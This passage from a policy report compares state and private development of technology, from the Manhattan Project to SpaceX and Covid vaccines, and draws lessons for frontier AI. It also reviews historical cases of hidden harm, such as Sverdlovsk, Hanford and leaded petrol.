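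Barnett and Scher reply that the risk of disaster is much higher. At a 95% risk, each government has only a 2.5% chance of winning the race, so either would give up very little by stopping first. They suggest that if the United States had a large enough lead, it could pause on its own and use the time to negotiate. The pause would be a sacrifice, which would help persuade China that the United States was serious. With a small lead, both countries would have to stop at the same time.

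Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, question whether there has to be a race. They argue that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first, and that American efforts to win could provoke it into trying. A race could also start a war, because each side might fear that the other was close to gaining a decisive advantage. The Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts already treat Anthropic's work inside the National Security Agency as proof that American laboratories serve the state, which gives the argument some support.

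A country that is not racing might still refuse to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. The Cairo Review expected talks between the two governments to produce, at best, narrow understandings on matters such as incident reporting, while competition over the most capable models continued. But the United States could put parts of the off switch in place without those talks, by locating the large data centres on its own territory and deciding who has the authority to shut them down. Barnett and Scher suggest a purely American version as a possible first step.

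## Speed and cost: what states and companies have built

Almost every famous technology project combined public money with private engineering, so it is hard to tell from the record whether states or companies build faster or more cheaply. People who want a national AI project often cite the atomic bomb and the Moon landings as proof that states do, while their opponents cite the transistor and SpaceX's rockets as proof that companies do. It is more useful to ask who paid for each project, who did the work, how long it took, what it cost and who owned the result.

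### The Manhattan Project

In December 1942, President Roosevelt gave final approval to build an atomic bomb. Scientists tested one in New Mexico 31 months later, in July 1945. The US Army directed the project and the government owned the plants, but companies built and ran most of them. Los Alamos, the best-known site, accounted for about 4% of the project's spending. More than four-fifths went to the factories that made the bomb fuel, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State.

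The chemical company DuPont designed, built and ran the Hanford reactors. Critics had accused it of profiteering in the First World War, so it accepted a fee of one dollar on top of its costs and gave up any patents. The project's physicists had planned a reactor with about 1,500 fuel channels, but DuPont's engineers, used to leaving a margin for error in chemical plants, insisted on 2,004. When the first reactor started up in September 1944, it lost power within hours because the reaction produced a form of xenon that absorbs neutrons. The operators solved the problem by loading fuel into the extra channels.

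The Manhattan Project was fast but expensive. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, it cost $2.2 billion between 1942 and 1946, or about $22 billion in 2008 dollars. The first estimate, for 1942 to 1944, was $148 million. The final cost was about fifteen times higher partly because the Army paid for both enriched uranium and plutonium, since nobody knew which bomb fuel would be ready first. The Army needed only the approval of a few congressional leaders to fund both, whereas a company would have had to persuade its investors. The original budget also left out the cost of cleaning up contamination at the plants.

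### Apollo and the energy programme that followed

Congress agreed to fund the Apollo programme in 1961, and astronauts landed on the Moon eight years later. The US space agency, NASA, planned the missions and owned the hardware. Its staff grew from roughly 10,000 in 1960 to nearly 35,000 in 1964, but about ten times as many people worked on Apollo for contractors and universities. Grumman built the lunar lander, for example, and Boeing built the first stage of the Saturn V rocket.

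NASA put the total cost of Apollo at $19.4 billion, which the Congressional Research Service converts to $98 billion in 2008 dollars. *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026) gives just over $300 billion in 2025 dollars. Dreier's figure is higher partly because of ordinary inflation since 2008, and partly because the underlying data use a price index specific to NASA's costs and count related work such as the Gemini flights.

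The Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost 0.4% of US GDP in their most expensive years. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) treats this as an annual figure and equates it to $100 billion today, but neither programme sustained that rate of spending.

NASA's current Moon programme, Artemis, has moved much more slowly than Apollo, and NASA now plans to land astronauts in 2028. Dreier calculates that Artemis has received about $6 billion a year since 2017, while Apollo's funding peaked at roughly $42 billion a year, after adjusting for inflation. State control alone does not explain Apollo's speed. Its early surge of money let engineers work on many problems at once, whereas Artemis received about the same amount each year whatever difficulties it faced.

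Large budgets did not guarantee success. After the 1973 oil crisis, the US government spent $118 billion (in 2008 dollars) on energy research over 35 years, more than the Congressional Research Service's figure for Apollo, but most people consider the results less impressive. One part of this effort, the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, backed large plants that industry thought too risky, and closed in 1986 after oil prices had fallen. The Congressional Research Service points to two differences between energy research and the atomic bomb and Apollo programs. The bomb and the Moon landing were single, clear goals, while energy research had to produce fuel that was cheap, clean and secure at once. The government was also the only customer for a bomb or a Moon rocket, while private buyers could refuse a new fuel that cost too much.

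This comparison raises a problem for Chessen and Martell, who want an AI programme modelled on Apollo because Apollo was open and civilian. Their programme would spread AI through schools and small businesses, improve health care, fund alternative research, protect models, collect data, build power stations and manage relations with China. With so many aims and private customers, it looks more like the energy programme than like Apollo.

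### Bell Labs and the transistor

In December 1947, researchers at Bell Labs made the first transistor, the switch on which all modern computers depend. Bell Labs belonged to the telephone company AT&T, which controlled 98% of American long-distance telephone facilities. Few other companies could have afforded such a laboratory. Regulators allowed AT&T a set rate of return, so its customers largely paid for the research through their telephone bills. In 1950 the laboratory had about 6,000 employees, some of whom did basic science with no product in mind.

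A government lawsuit helped the transistor spread. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate AT&T from its manufacturing company, Western Electric, accusing the group of keeping competitors out of the telephone equipment market. While the case was pending, AT&T's managers did not want to draw attention to the company's market power by charging high prices for transistor licences. In April 1952 they invited 40 companies to a nine-day course on the technology, and 30 of them then bought licences for an advance payment of $25,000 each.

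The case ended in 1956 with a consent decree, a court-enforceable settlement. AT&T avoided a breakup, partly because the Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs, lobbied against one. But the company had to license its 7,820 existing patents for free to almost anyone who asked and stay out of every industry except telecommunications.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured what happened next by counting how often later patents cited Bell's. They compared each Bell patent with other owners' patents from the same year and technical class that had the same number of earlier citations. The 2017 version of the study matched 4,533 Bell patents to 70,180 others. Citations of the two groups followed the same trend until 1954. Over the next few years, other companies cited the Bell patents 17% more than the comparison implied. The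 increase was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors but only about 6% among large, old companies. The American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021) reports a rough estimate that the additional patents were worth up to $5.8 billion.

Nearly all of the increase came from outside telecommunications. A start-up could now use Bell's patents for free to build a better telephone, but it had no way to reach customers, because AT&T's local companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones.

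The transistor patents offer a separate test because AT&T began licensing them in 1952. Citations of these patents rose by 52%, although Watzinger and colleagues warn that such an unusual invention might have attracted more research anyway. Citations did not jump again when the licences became free in 1956, so being able to get a licence on standard terms seems to have mattered more than the price. Gilbert (2019) notes that AT&T might have licensed its patents without the decree, but nobody could be sure that it would.

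In this case, a private monopoly made the invention, and government pressure helped other companies build on it. An AI policy could also separate inventing a technology from building on it, for example by leaving frontier developers in private hands but requiring them to license some of their methods. Patents suit this approach better than models do, because a published patent already explains how the invention works. A developer that had to share its methods would reveal secrets, some of which might be dangerous.

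### Falcon 9 and the Space Launch System

NASA needed a way to carry cargo to the International Space Station once it retired the Space Shuttle. In 2006 it offered companies a fixed sum towards developing their own rockets and spacecraft, and the companies had to fund the rest themselves. Zapata reports in *An Assessment of Cost Improvements in the NASA COTS/CRS Program* that NASA gave SpaceX $396 million by 2011 and SpaceX invested $454 million. SpaceX kept ownership of everything it built. Its Falcon 9 rocket first flew in 2010, and its Dragon capsule reached the station in May 2012.

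SpaceX spent about $300 million developing the Falcon 9 rocket and $90 million on a smaller predecessor, and NASA verified both figures. NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) used the agency's cost model to estimate what Falcon 9 would have cost to develop under NASA's usual methods. The first estimate was $3.98 billion, about ten times what SpaceX had spent on both rockets. Supporters of commercial spaceflight often repeat this comparison.

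NASA revised the tenfold figure after its staff visited SpaceX and found that they had counted some parts in the wrong place and underestimated how much SpaceX was reusing. When they ran the model again, the estimate under traditional methods fell to $1.38 billion, and the estimate for a fixed-price contract was $443 million. Only the traditional estimate included the contractor's fee, programme support and a reserve for unexpected costs. Without those items, it is about $900 million, or roughly twice the fixed-price estimate.

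| NASA's estimate for Falcon 9 | Traditional methods | Commercial methods |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate | $3,977 million | $1,695 million |
| Revised estimate | $1,383 million | $443 million |
| Revised, without fee, support and reserve | $900 million | $443 million |

Removing those items may be too generous to NASA, since fees and support are part of what its usual methods cost. SpaceX's $390 million also had to cover any unexpected problems. A saving of between half and three-quarters therefore seems more likely than nine-tenths. Even this estimate depends on a model whose database contained no commercial projects, as NASA acknowledged in a separate presentation. The analysts had to enter their own assumptions that a commercial team would be leaner and face less oversight, so the model's results are not evidence that either saves money. SpaceX credited its small workforce, its cheap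 facilities and making parts in-house, since it estimated that each dollar of work sent to a subcontractor actually cost between $3 and $5.

Launch prices show a similar pattern. Jones (2018), in *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost*, compared the Shuttle's cost of $54,500 per kilogram with Falcon 9's advertised price of $2,720, a twentyfold reduction. But customers rarely fill a rocket, and cargo for the station needs a spacecraft as well as a rocket. Zapata found that cargo delivered to the station cost about $272,000 per kilogram on the Shuttle and between $89,000 and $135,000 on the two commercial services. The prices NASA pays may also not all be falling. Space Insider's *Study Finds NASA Launch Costs Are Rising, Defying Market Assumptions* (2025) describes research that found payments to launch companies rose by 4% a year, perhaps because government customers ask for additional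 safety work and customisation.

The Space Launch System (SLS), the rocket for Artemis, is the usual example of the older approach. Congress ordered it in 2010, and it first flew in 2022. In January 2024, Scott told Congress in *Key Challenges Facing NASA's Artemis Campaign* that each of the first four launches would cost at least $4.2 billion, including the Orion crew capsule and ground systems but excluding $42 billion of development. The rocket alone cost about $2.5 billion, some 40 times the advertised price of a Falcon 9. SLS lifts around four times as much into low orbit, however, so it costs roughly ten times as much per kilogram.

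Boeing and other companies built SLS, so it is not a test of state against private engineering. The government owns it and hires the companies under "cost-plus" contracts, which repay their costs and add a fee, so the taxpayer pays when the work costs more than expected. The engineering company Bechtel won a $383 million contract in 2019 for a second launch platform, and by February 2026 its value had grown to almost $1.6 billion. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination* (2026) faults both Bechtel, for underestimating the job, and NASA, for signing the contract before it had settled the design of the rocket that the platform would carry. The platform was one of four Artemis systems whose combined contract value rose from about $2.8 billion to $5.9 billion before NASA decided to cancel or repurpose them.

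Fixed prices work badly when the customer has not decided what it wants. In 2021, NASA agreed to pay $1.3 billion, mostly at a fixed price, for the living quarters of a planned station in lunar orbit. The schedule had less than a 1% chance of success, according to several analyses. NASA switched to cost-plus in 2024, and the contract had reached $1.9 billion when work stopped in April 2026. Companies can also misjudge a fixed-price job. The trade publication Payload estimates that Boeing lost $1.5 billion on its Starliner crew capsule, although Boeing had to bear that loss itself.

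NASA is now looking to private companies for some work and moving other work in-house. According to Fortune (2026), it asked other companies for alternatives to its SLS rocket about a week before SLS carried four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026. Byrne (2026) reported in February that NASA also plans to turn some contractors into federal employees.

These cases suggest that a state saves money by paying a fixed price for a service it can describe precisely, such as delivering cargo to a known orbit. A safe superintelligence is much harder to specify in a fixed-price contract. A government that ordered one from a private developer might still end up paying for overruns, as it does with SLS.

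### The race to sequence the human genome

The sequencing of the human genome is the closest thing to a direct contest between a public project and a company. The public Human Genome Project began in 1990 as an international effort to read the complete sequence of human DNA, funded mostly by the US government and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity. Universities and research institutes did the work. In May 1998, the biologist Craig Venter and an American instrument maker announced a company, soon named Celera, that would sequence the genome in three years for about $300 million. The public project responded by moving its target date from 2005 to 2003. The two sides announced drafts together in June 2000, and the public project finished in April 2003 after spending about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars.

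The cost totals for Celera and the public project cover different things, so the ninefold gap between them is not a like-for-like comparison. The public budget also paid for genetic maps, sequencing other species and developing the technology. Celera started eight years later with faster machines, and it used the public project's data to help assemble its own draft. It stopped at that draft, while the public project continued to a nearly complete sequence. The clearest benefit of the contest was speed, since Celera's challenge led the public project to work faster.

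The two sides also had different rules about who could use the results. The public laboratories put new sequences online within 24 hours. Celera let academics see its data but forbade them to redistribute it, and companies that wanted to develop products had to negotiate a licence. The restrictions on each gene stopped mattering once the public project had sequenced it too, which took at most about two years.

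In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), the economist Heidi Williams compared later research on about 1,700 genes that were available only from Celera in 2001 with research on genes that were already public. Her measures included scientific papers linking a gene to a disease and genetic tests that patients could buy. Celera's restrictions reduced this later work by roughly 20 to 30%, and the gap persisted after the restrictions ended.

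Public scientists might have sequenced the most interesting genes first and left Celera with less interesting ones. To check this, Williams also followed the same genes over time and found that research on them increased once they became public. The study compares research on Celera's genes with the research that would have happened if they had been public from the start. But without Celera, the genes might have remained unsequenced for another year or two, so the result does not show that the company slowed genetics overall.

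The effect of private ownership varied across studies. Watzinger and colleagues cite later work by Sampat and Williams that found gene patents had no effect on follow-on research. A patent holder has to publish the sequence, and scientists can often study it without asking, whereas Celera's contracts restricted the data themselves. Today's closed AI models are more like Celera's database than a patent, because outsiders can use them only on the developer's terms. But users can build products with a model from the day it goes on sale, so closed models may hinder later research less than Celera's contracts did.

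### Wartime contracts and pandemic vaccines

During the Second World War, the US government also paid for research through a civilian agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development. The agency signed more than 2,000 contracts with universities and companies, worth about half a billion dollars in total, and did little research itself. The contracts covered radar, penicillin, explosives and much else. Contractors often kept the patents and gave the government a free licence.

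Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat traced the long-term effects in *America, Jump-Started* (2023). They used patents from these contracts to measure how much wartime money had reached each county in each technology. They then compared heavily funded counties and technologies with lightly funded ones, before and after the war. The heavily funded counties went on to produce more patents in the same technologies until at least the 1970s, and they also gained high-technology companies and jobs. Across the country, invention shifted towards the fields the agency had funded.

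The agency gave the most money to strong institutions such as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which might have pulled ahead anyway. Gross and Sampat's comparison with earlier trends makes that explanation less likely. It is harder to say how much of the local growth was new and how much came from scientists and companies moving from other places. Still, the study is good evidence that a government can change the direction of a country's technology for decades without owning any laboratories.

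Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines, used contracts in a similar way. The government announced it in May 2020 and committed more than $10 billion to six vaccines from different companies. It paid for factories and doses before the trials had finished, so taxpayers would lose money if a vaccine failed, but production would not have to wait months for the results. The US drug regulator authorised two of the vaccines in December 2020, a third in February 2021 and a fourth in 2022, but never authorised the other two.

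The companies owned the vaccines but received different amounts of public support. Moderna received roughly $1 billion for development and had worked on its vaccine with government scientists. Pfizer accepted no American research money and relied on an advance order worth $1.95 billion, although its German partner, BioNTech, had help from the German government. Both vaccines also built on decades of publicly funded research, which the programme's budget does not include. The seven months therefore cover only the time it took to finish and test the vaccines, since the technology behind them had already been invented.

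In *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025), the economist Sebastien Laye proposes a similar partnership for AI. The government would set goals and tests, fund a few ambitious projects, coordinate computing power and protect the laboratories from spies. Laye is certain that within a year this would produce an AI that makes AI research ten times faster.

Vaccine makers were unwilling to build factories for a product that might fail its trials, so under Warp Speed the government took over that risk. AI companies mostly do not have this problem, as they have been willing to build data centres with their investors' money. Warp Speed would be a better model for the security work and research on control that Harris and Harris wanted the government to pay for. The programme also had a clear end point, because a trial could show whether a vaccine prevented disease. Laye's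 plan would need an equally clear test for AI.

### The year the Post Office ran the telephones

The US government once took over the country's leading communications technology. In July 1918, during the First World War, Congress gave President Wilson the power to control the telephone and telegraph companies. The Post Office took charge on 1 August. It left AT&T's managers in place and promised the company enough money to cover its interest and dividends.

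The postmaster general, Albert Burleson, had wanted public ownership for years and hoped to show that it would bring cheaper service. Instead, he introduced a charge for connecting new telephones and raised long-distance rates. Operators in New England went on strike in April 1919, and Congress ended the experiment that summer, a year after it began.

In *The Wires Go to War* (2013), Michael Janson and Christopher Yoo argue that Burleson did more than AT&T's president to turn the telephone industry back into a monopoly, because he wanted a single national system like the postal service. They also think the government gave the telephones back partly because it struggled to oversee an industry that needed constant investment and whose technology kept changing.

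One year of wartime inflation is too short a period to show whether a state would have built a worse network, and many European governments ran their telephones for decades. The episode is more useful as evidence of what a takeover changes. The same people ran the same exchanges, but the government became responsible for prices and for funding new equipment. A government that nationalised an AI developer and kept its staff would take on the same responsibilities at much greater expense.

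### Applying the record to AI

The table shows separately who paid for each project above, who did the work and who owned it. Companies did most of the work in the state's two most famous successes, and several of the private successes used public money or data.

| Project | Who paid | Who did most of the work | Who owned the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | US government | Companies and universities, under the Army | US government |
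| Apollo | US government | Companies, under NASA | US government |
| Transistor | AT&T, through telephone bills | Bell Labs | AT&T, which later had to license its patents |
| Falcon 9 and Dragon | SpaceX and NASA | SpaceX | SpaceX |
| SLS | US government | Boeing and other companies | US government |
| Human Genome Project | Governments and a charity | Universities and research institutes | Nobody; the data were public |
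| Celera's genome | Investors | Celera, with some public data | Celera, until the public project caught up |
| Covid-19 vaccines | Companies and governments | Companies, some with government scientists | Companies |

Because of these mixtures, nobody can count the successes of states and companies separately. The private companies in the table also had the state as a customer or partner at some point. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, reports that since 2008 the Defense Department and NASA have committed over $48 billion to SpaceX and one competitor, United Launch Alliance. SpaceX would probably have grown much more slowly without those orders.

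The table also leaves out most of the failures. People remember the Manhattan Project and SpaceX better than the Synthetic Fuels Corporation or Rocketplane Kistler, which won money from the same NASA programme as SpaceX but never delivered any cargo. Omitting failures makes both state and private development look cheaper than they are. If five companies each spend $400 million and only one produces a working rocket, the industry has spent $2 billion on that rocket. Investors bear most of the loss when private attempts fail, which benefits taxpayers, but the money has still been spent. State projects can fail more expensively because officials may keep paying after investors would have stopped, though the same persistence let the Army finish the bomb after spending fifteen times its first estimate.

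Unlike most of these technologies, frontier AI had customers and investors before officials began to discuss a national project. The government paid for the atomic bomb and the Moon rocket when there were no other buyers. Harris and Harris expected the largest cloud companies to spend $300 billion in 2025, about three times the $100 billion that Chessen and Martell give as today's equivalent of Apollo's peak. AI researchers also work for companies. The Washington Examiner describes a workshop at which six forecasters and five policy experts doubted, largely for this reason, that the US government could run a Cold War-style project.

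A state that took over frontier AI would therefore mostly replace private money and gain little speed. It could add more by paying for work that has no obvious customer, as governments did with the atomic bomb, the Moon landings and vaccine factories that might have stood idle. If investors lost interest in AI, the case for public funding would become stronger, because the government might then be the only funder willing to wait.

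The studies of Bell's patents and Celera's genes both treat more follow-on work as a benefit. That is reasonable for transistors and genetic tests, but less clearly so for an AI model that can find flaws in other people's software, because easy access helps criminals as well as the start-ups that build on it. A government might then prefer a technology to spread slowly, even if that meant less innovation, and a builder's ability to keep secrets would matter as much as its speed.

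## Safety and secrecy: how states and companies have handled harm

A developer that can protect its designs from theft can often hide its accidents from the public too. How carefully it works depends partly on who gains from cutting corners. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) uses a well-known economic model of this problem to analyze when a government should use its own employees and when it should hire a private contractor.

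### Shortcuts that no contract forbids

Who owns a facility matters because contracts have gaps. If a contract could specify everything, the government could demand the same work from any owner. A prison contract can fix the number of meals a day, for example, but it can hardly list every situation in which a guard may use force. The owner decides what the contract leaves out, so a private owner can change how the facility runs without the government's approval, which a state employee would need.

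In the model, a manager can put effort *e* into cutting costs, which saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e). The manager can also put effort *i* into improving quality, which is worth β(i) after expenses. Society does best if the manager maximises

c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i

A private owner maximises

c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i

The harm b(e) is missing from the owner's sum because the government bears it. Only half of the improvement counts because the owner has to bargain with the government over payment for it, and Hart and colleagues assume that they split the gain equally. A state employee maximises

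(λ/2) × [c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i

Here λ is the share of the gain that the government cannot get without this particular employee. It is 1 for someone irreplaceable and close to 0 if anyone else could carry out the idea.

Suppose a laboratory manager finds a shortcut that takes no effort, saves 10 and causes 40 of harm that the contract does not mention. The manager could also develop a safety improvement worth 50 with 20 of effort. For a state employee, λ is 0.5.

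| | Net value to society | Private owner | State employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 10 − 40 = −30 | Keeps the 10 and takes it | Gains nothing, because the government would refuse, and does not take it |
| Safety improvement | 50 − 20 = +30 | Bargains for 25, which is more than 20, and makes it | Could claim only 12.5, which is less than 20, and does not make it |
| Total | | 0 | 0 |

With these numbers, the two arrangements do equally well. If the shortcut caused 50 of harm, the state would come out ahead by 10, and if it caused 30, the private owner would. A state employee with a λ above 0.8 would make the improvement too. The private owner would also reach the best possible total, 30, if an inspector could prove the harm and make the owner pay for it.

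In the model, private ownership is better when cutting costs does little damage or a contract can limit the damage, and when new ideas matter a great deal. State ownership is better when the damage is large and either there is little to improve or state employees are hard to replace. The case for private ownership is weaker where officials take bribes for contracts and stronger where they hand out state jobs to supporters.

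Hart and colleagues would leave weapons production to companies, because a government can specify how a weapon should perform. They would keep the armed forces public, because a government can dismiss a general it suspects of treason but might have to wait for a private owner of nuclear weapons to break the contract before it could act. They also lean towards public prisons. In a 15-month comparison in Tennessee, a private prison reported 214 injuries, while two state prisons reported 21 and 51, although the prisons may have counted differently. A frontier model is like a weapon in that a buyer can specify what it should be able to do, but like a prison in that nobody can yet write down everything that would make it safe.

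*Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* rejects the model's assumption that state managers are simply easier to replace. It attributes their weak incentives to their lack of control and to governments' greater willingness to cover overspending. The published model also assumes that a shortcut never does more harm than it saves, and that the government can see the harm even if it cannot prove it in court. In the example above, a government that knew about the shortcut in time could pay the owner not to take it, so the owner's choice does most damage when the government finds out too late.

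The basic model also assumes that officials want what is best for society. It is therefore of little use for understanding a state that hides harm from its own citizens, as happened in several of the worst historical cases.

### Biopreparat and the Sverdlovsk leak

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons, in 1972. Over the next two years, its leaders created an organisation to develop and produce such weapons behind a front of civilian research. It later became known as Biopreparat. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) reports that Biopreparat had 52 sites and probably employed at least 50,000 people at its height. Civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any site. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that Soviet biology had fallen behind, and that scientists who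 wanted to introduce genetic engineering won support by stressing its military uses.

An accident nearly exposed the weapons work in 1979. On 2 April, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths that followed on contaminated meat, and the KGB, the security service, confiscated the hospital records. When Soviet doctors presented the meat story in the United States in 1988, several American scientists found it plausible.

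One of those scientists, the biologist Matthew Meselson, finally reached the city with colleagues in 1992. Using a government compensation list, gravestones, pathologists' notes and interviews with families, they identified 66 people who had died and 11 who had survived (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*). They mapped where 66 of these 77 people had probably been during the first week of April. Sixty had been in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres downwind from the laboratory. Livestock had died in villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. The wind blew in that direction for most of 2 April but seldom during the rest of the month. The release may have weighed less than a gram.

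People probably died because of the false explanation. Local health teams gave antibiotics to patients' households and vaccinated tens of thousands of people, but doctors did not confirm anthrax until 11 April, and officials spent time burning meat at checkpoints. The most common gap between exposure and illness was nine or ten days, so doctors could have treated many people before they fell ill if the laboratory had raised the alarm at once. Someone there may well have known. According to the NZ Herald, a retired intelligence officer told a Russian journalist that telephone intercepts had revealed a technician's failure to replace a safety filter.

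Soviet officials kept lying about their biological weapons programme after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in October 1989. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, published internal papers from these months. In January 1990, the Foreign Ministry proposed telling the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation, but the defence minister blocked the proposal. In May, the Politburo member in charge of military industry sent President Gorbachev a misleading account of the programme. In August, the foreign minister was still telling his American counterpart that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons.

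Nobody outside the programme had both the knowledge and the freedom to object. In *Biohazard*, Alibek, Biopreparat's former first deputy chief, recalls that the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, the Academy of Sciences and the KGB all took part. The truth came out through defectors and the collapse of the Soviet state. President Yeltsin, who had run the Communist Party in Sverdlovsk in 1979, admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. He said he had not spoken earlier because nobody had asked him (Los Angeles Times, 1992). Under President Putin, Russian officials again claimed that the programme had been purely defensive.

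### Hanford

The United States had a free press and an elected legislature, but for decades it also hid harm caused by its nuclear weapons programme. In 1995, President Clinton's Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments set out much of the record in its *ACHRE Report*. DuPont ran the government's plutonium plants at Hanford until General Electric took over after the war. Between 1944 and 1947 the site released nearly 685,000 curies of radioactive iodine into the air, and nobody told the people living downwind.

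During the war, DuPont proposed a practice evacuation. General Leslie Groves, who led the Manhattan Project, refused because it would have wrecked the project's security. In 1946, security agents took a DuPont biologist around local farms and introduced him as an expert from the Department of Agriculture. He held a radiation detector to the animals' thyroids when the farmers weren't looking.

Hanford's safety improved under state ownership. The Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted nuclear technology and regulated its safety, took over in 1947 and asked an advisory panel to review the site. The panel concluded that the wartime level of risk was no longer justified. Staff let the fuel cool longer before processing it, so more iodine decayed. They also fitted equipment to remove iodine from the exhaust. By 1949, daily emissions had fallen to a thousandth of their wartime peak.

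But officials could still set these precautions aside in secret. On 3 December 1949, in the Green Run, Hanford deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine to test ways of detecting Soviet plutonium plants. Workers processed fuel that had cooled for 16 days instead of the usual 90 to 100, and left the iodine scrubbers switched off. The weather trapped the plume nearby, and radioactivity on vegetation briefly reached 400 times the level officials considered acceptable over the long term. The Advisory Committee judged the effects on public health to be quite limited, but this was partly luck, because nobody yet knew that people, especially children, would absorb most of the iodine through milk from cows that had eaten contaminated grass.

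The Green Run stayed secret until 1986. Hanford also withheld figures on contaminated fish in the Columbia River for many years. Officials worried that the figures would help the Soviet Union estimate plutonium output, but also worried about public relations.

### The radiation experiments

Between 1944 and 1974, the US government supported about 4,000 experiments that exposed people to radiation. Most used small doses of radioactive tracers to study how the body works and probably did no physical harm, and the research contributed to new treatments for cancer and other diseases. Some experiments were much harder to defend. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found that researchers had given children radioactive iodine in studies that offered them no medical benefit. About 500 people in such studies faced more than minimal risk, with an expected 1.3 extra cases of thyroid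 cancer among them.

In the best-known experiments, doctors injected hospital patients with plutonium to learn how quickly the body got rid of it. The results helped protect workers, but the patients had nothing to gain, and doctors gave the first seventeen injections without written consent. The Advisory Committee found that in 1947 an official recommended keeping one report on the injections secret because it might lead to "a devastating lawsuit". A later, fuller report was not available to the public until 1971.

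The Atomic Energy Commission had a general policy of forbidding the release of any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", according to a 1947 memo quoted in Deseret News' *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994). In public, the Commission maintained that only national security justified secrecy.

The Commission had rules that should have prevented such abuses. In two letters in 1947, its general manager required that patients consent and have a reasonable chance of benefiting. But the Commission hardly circulated the letters, even among its own researchers, and patients could not insist on protections they had not been told about. The Advisory Committee found that officials used the new standard to decide which earlier experiments they could safely declassify. Experiments that had violated it stayed secret.

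*Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics, quotes the committee's conclusion that the radiation had probably done less damage than the secrecy and later dishonesty. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, and the committee had only fragmentary records for most of the experiments. The missing records added to the harm, because participants could not find out what had happened to them.

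### Leaded petrol

DuPont was also involved in one of the best-documented cases of a private industry playing down harm. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that the compound tetraethyl lead stopped car engines from knocking. In March 1922, Pierre du Pont, the president of General Motors, wrote to his brother Irénée, who ran DuPont, that the liquid was very poisonous if absorbed through the skin. When the US surgeon general asked about the danger to the public that December, Midgley admitted that nobody had done any experiments, but still predicted that the lead in an ordinary street would be undetectable. Leaded petrol went on sale two months later.

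General Motors paid a government agency, the Bureau of Mines, to test the exhaust fumes from leaded gasoline. The historians David Rosner and Gerald Markowitz found in the correspondence that the Bureau avoided the word "lead" and used the trade name "Ethyl". It also agreed to let the manufacturer approve its papers before publication. In October 1924, five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning and more than thirty others fell ill. Newspapers reported the deaths within days, and New York City banned the fuel.

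The companies selling leaded gasoline suspended sales in 1925 while a committee of outside experts studied about 250 drivers and garage workers. In 1926 the committee found no good reason for a ban, but warned that slower harm might appear after longer exposure and urged the government to keep studying the question. The government did not, and for the next four decades the industry funded most of the research, much of it under Robert Kehoe, the manufacturer's medical adviser.

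In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson, who had funding from outside the lead industry, calculated that typical Americans carried about a hundred times as much lead as their bodies would naturally contain. The Environmental Protection Agency began to restrict lead in petrol in 1973. Between 1976 and 1980, average levels of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than a third, closely following the decline in leaded petrol.

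The makers of leaded petrol behaved much like the private owner in the model, keeping the profits while other people bore the harm. But unlike the Soviet military, they could not stop newspapers from reporting deaths or scientists from publishing. They got their way for so long because the government let them approve its findings and then left the research to them.

### Recombinant DNA

Biologists took a more cautious approach to recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms. In 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists to pause certain experiments. In February 1975, about 140 researchers met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the risk. In 1976, the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, issued detailed rules that required secure laboratories for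 riskier experiments and banned a few outright.

A university that broke the rules could lose its federal grants. The rules did not bind companies without grants, although many companies promised to follow them. Bills to cover private laboratories failed in Congress in 1977 and 1978. Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance in 1977 that applied to every laboratory in the city, including private ones.

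Publicly funded scientists did not always follow safety rules. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using a carrier molecule that the government had not yet certified. They destroyed the clones and repeated the work, and most people learned of the breach only when the journal *Science* reported it months later.

No known outbreak has resulted from recombinant DNA research in universities or companies, and the government later relaxed its rules. This record is weak evidence that voluntary restraint keeps companies safe, because the experiments proved less dangerous than people had feared. Meanwhile, Soviet scientists were using the same technique to make germs resistant to antibiotics. The main lesson for AI is that conditions on public research money would miss most frontier developers, because private investors pay for their models.

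### Reactors under new owners

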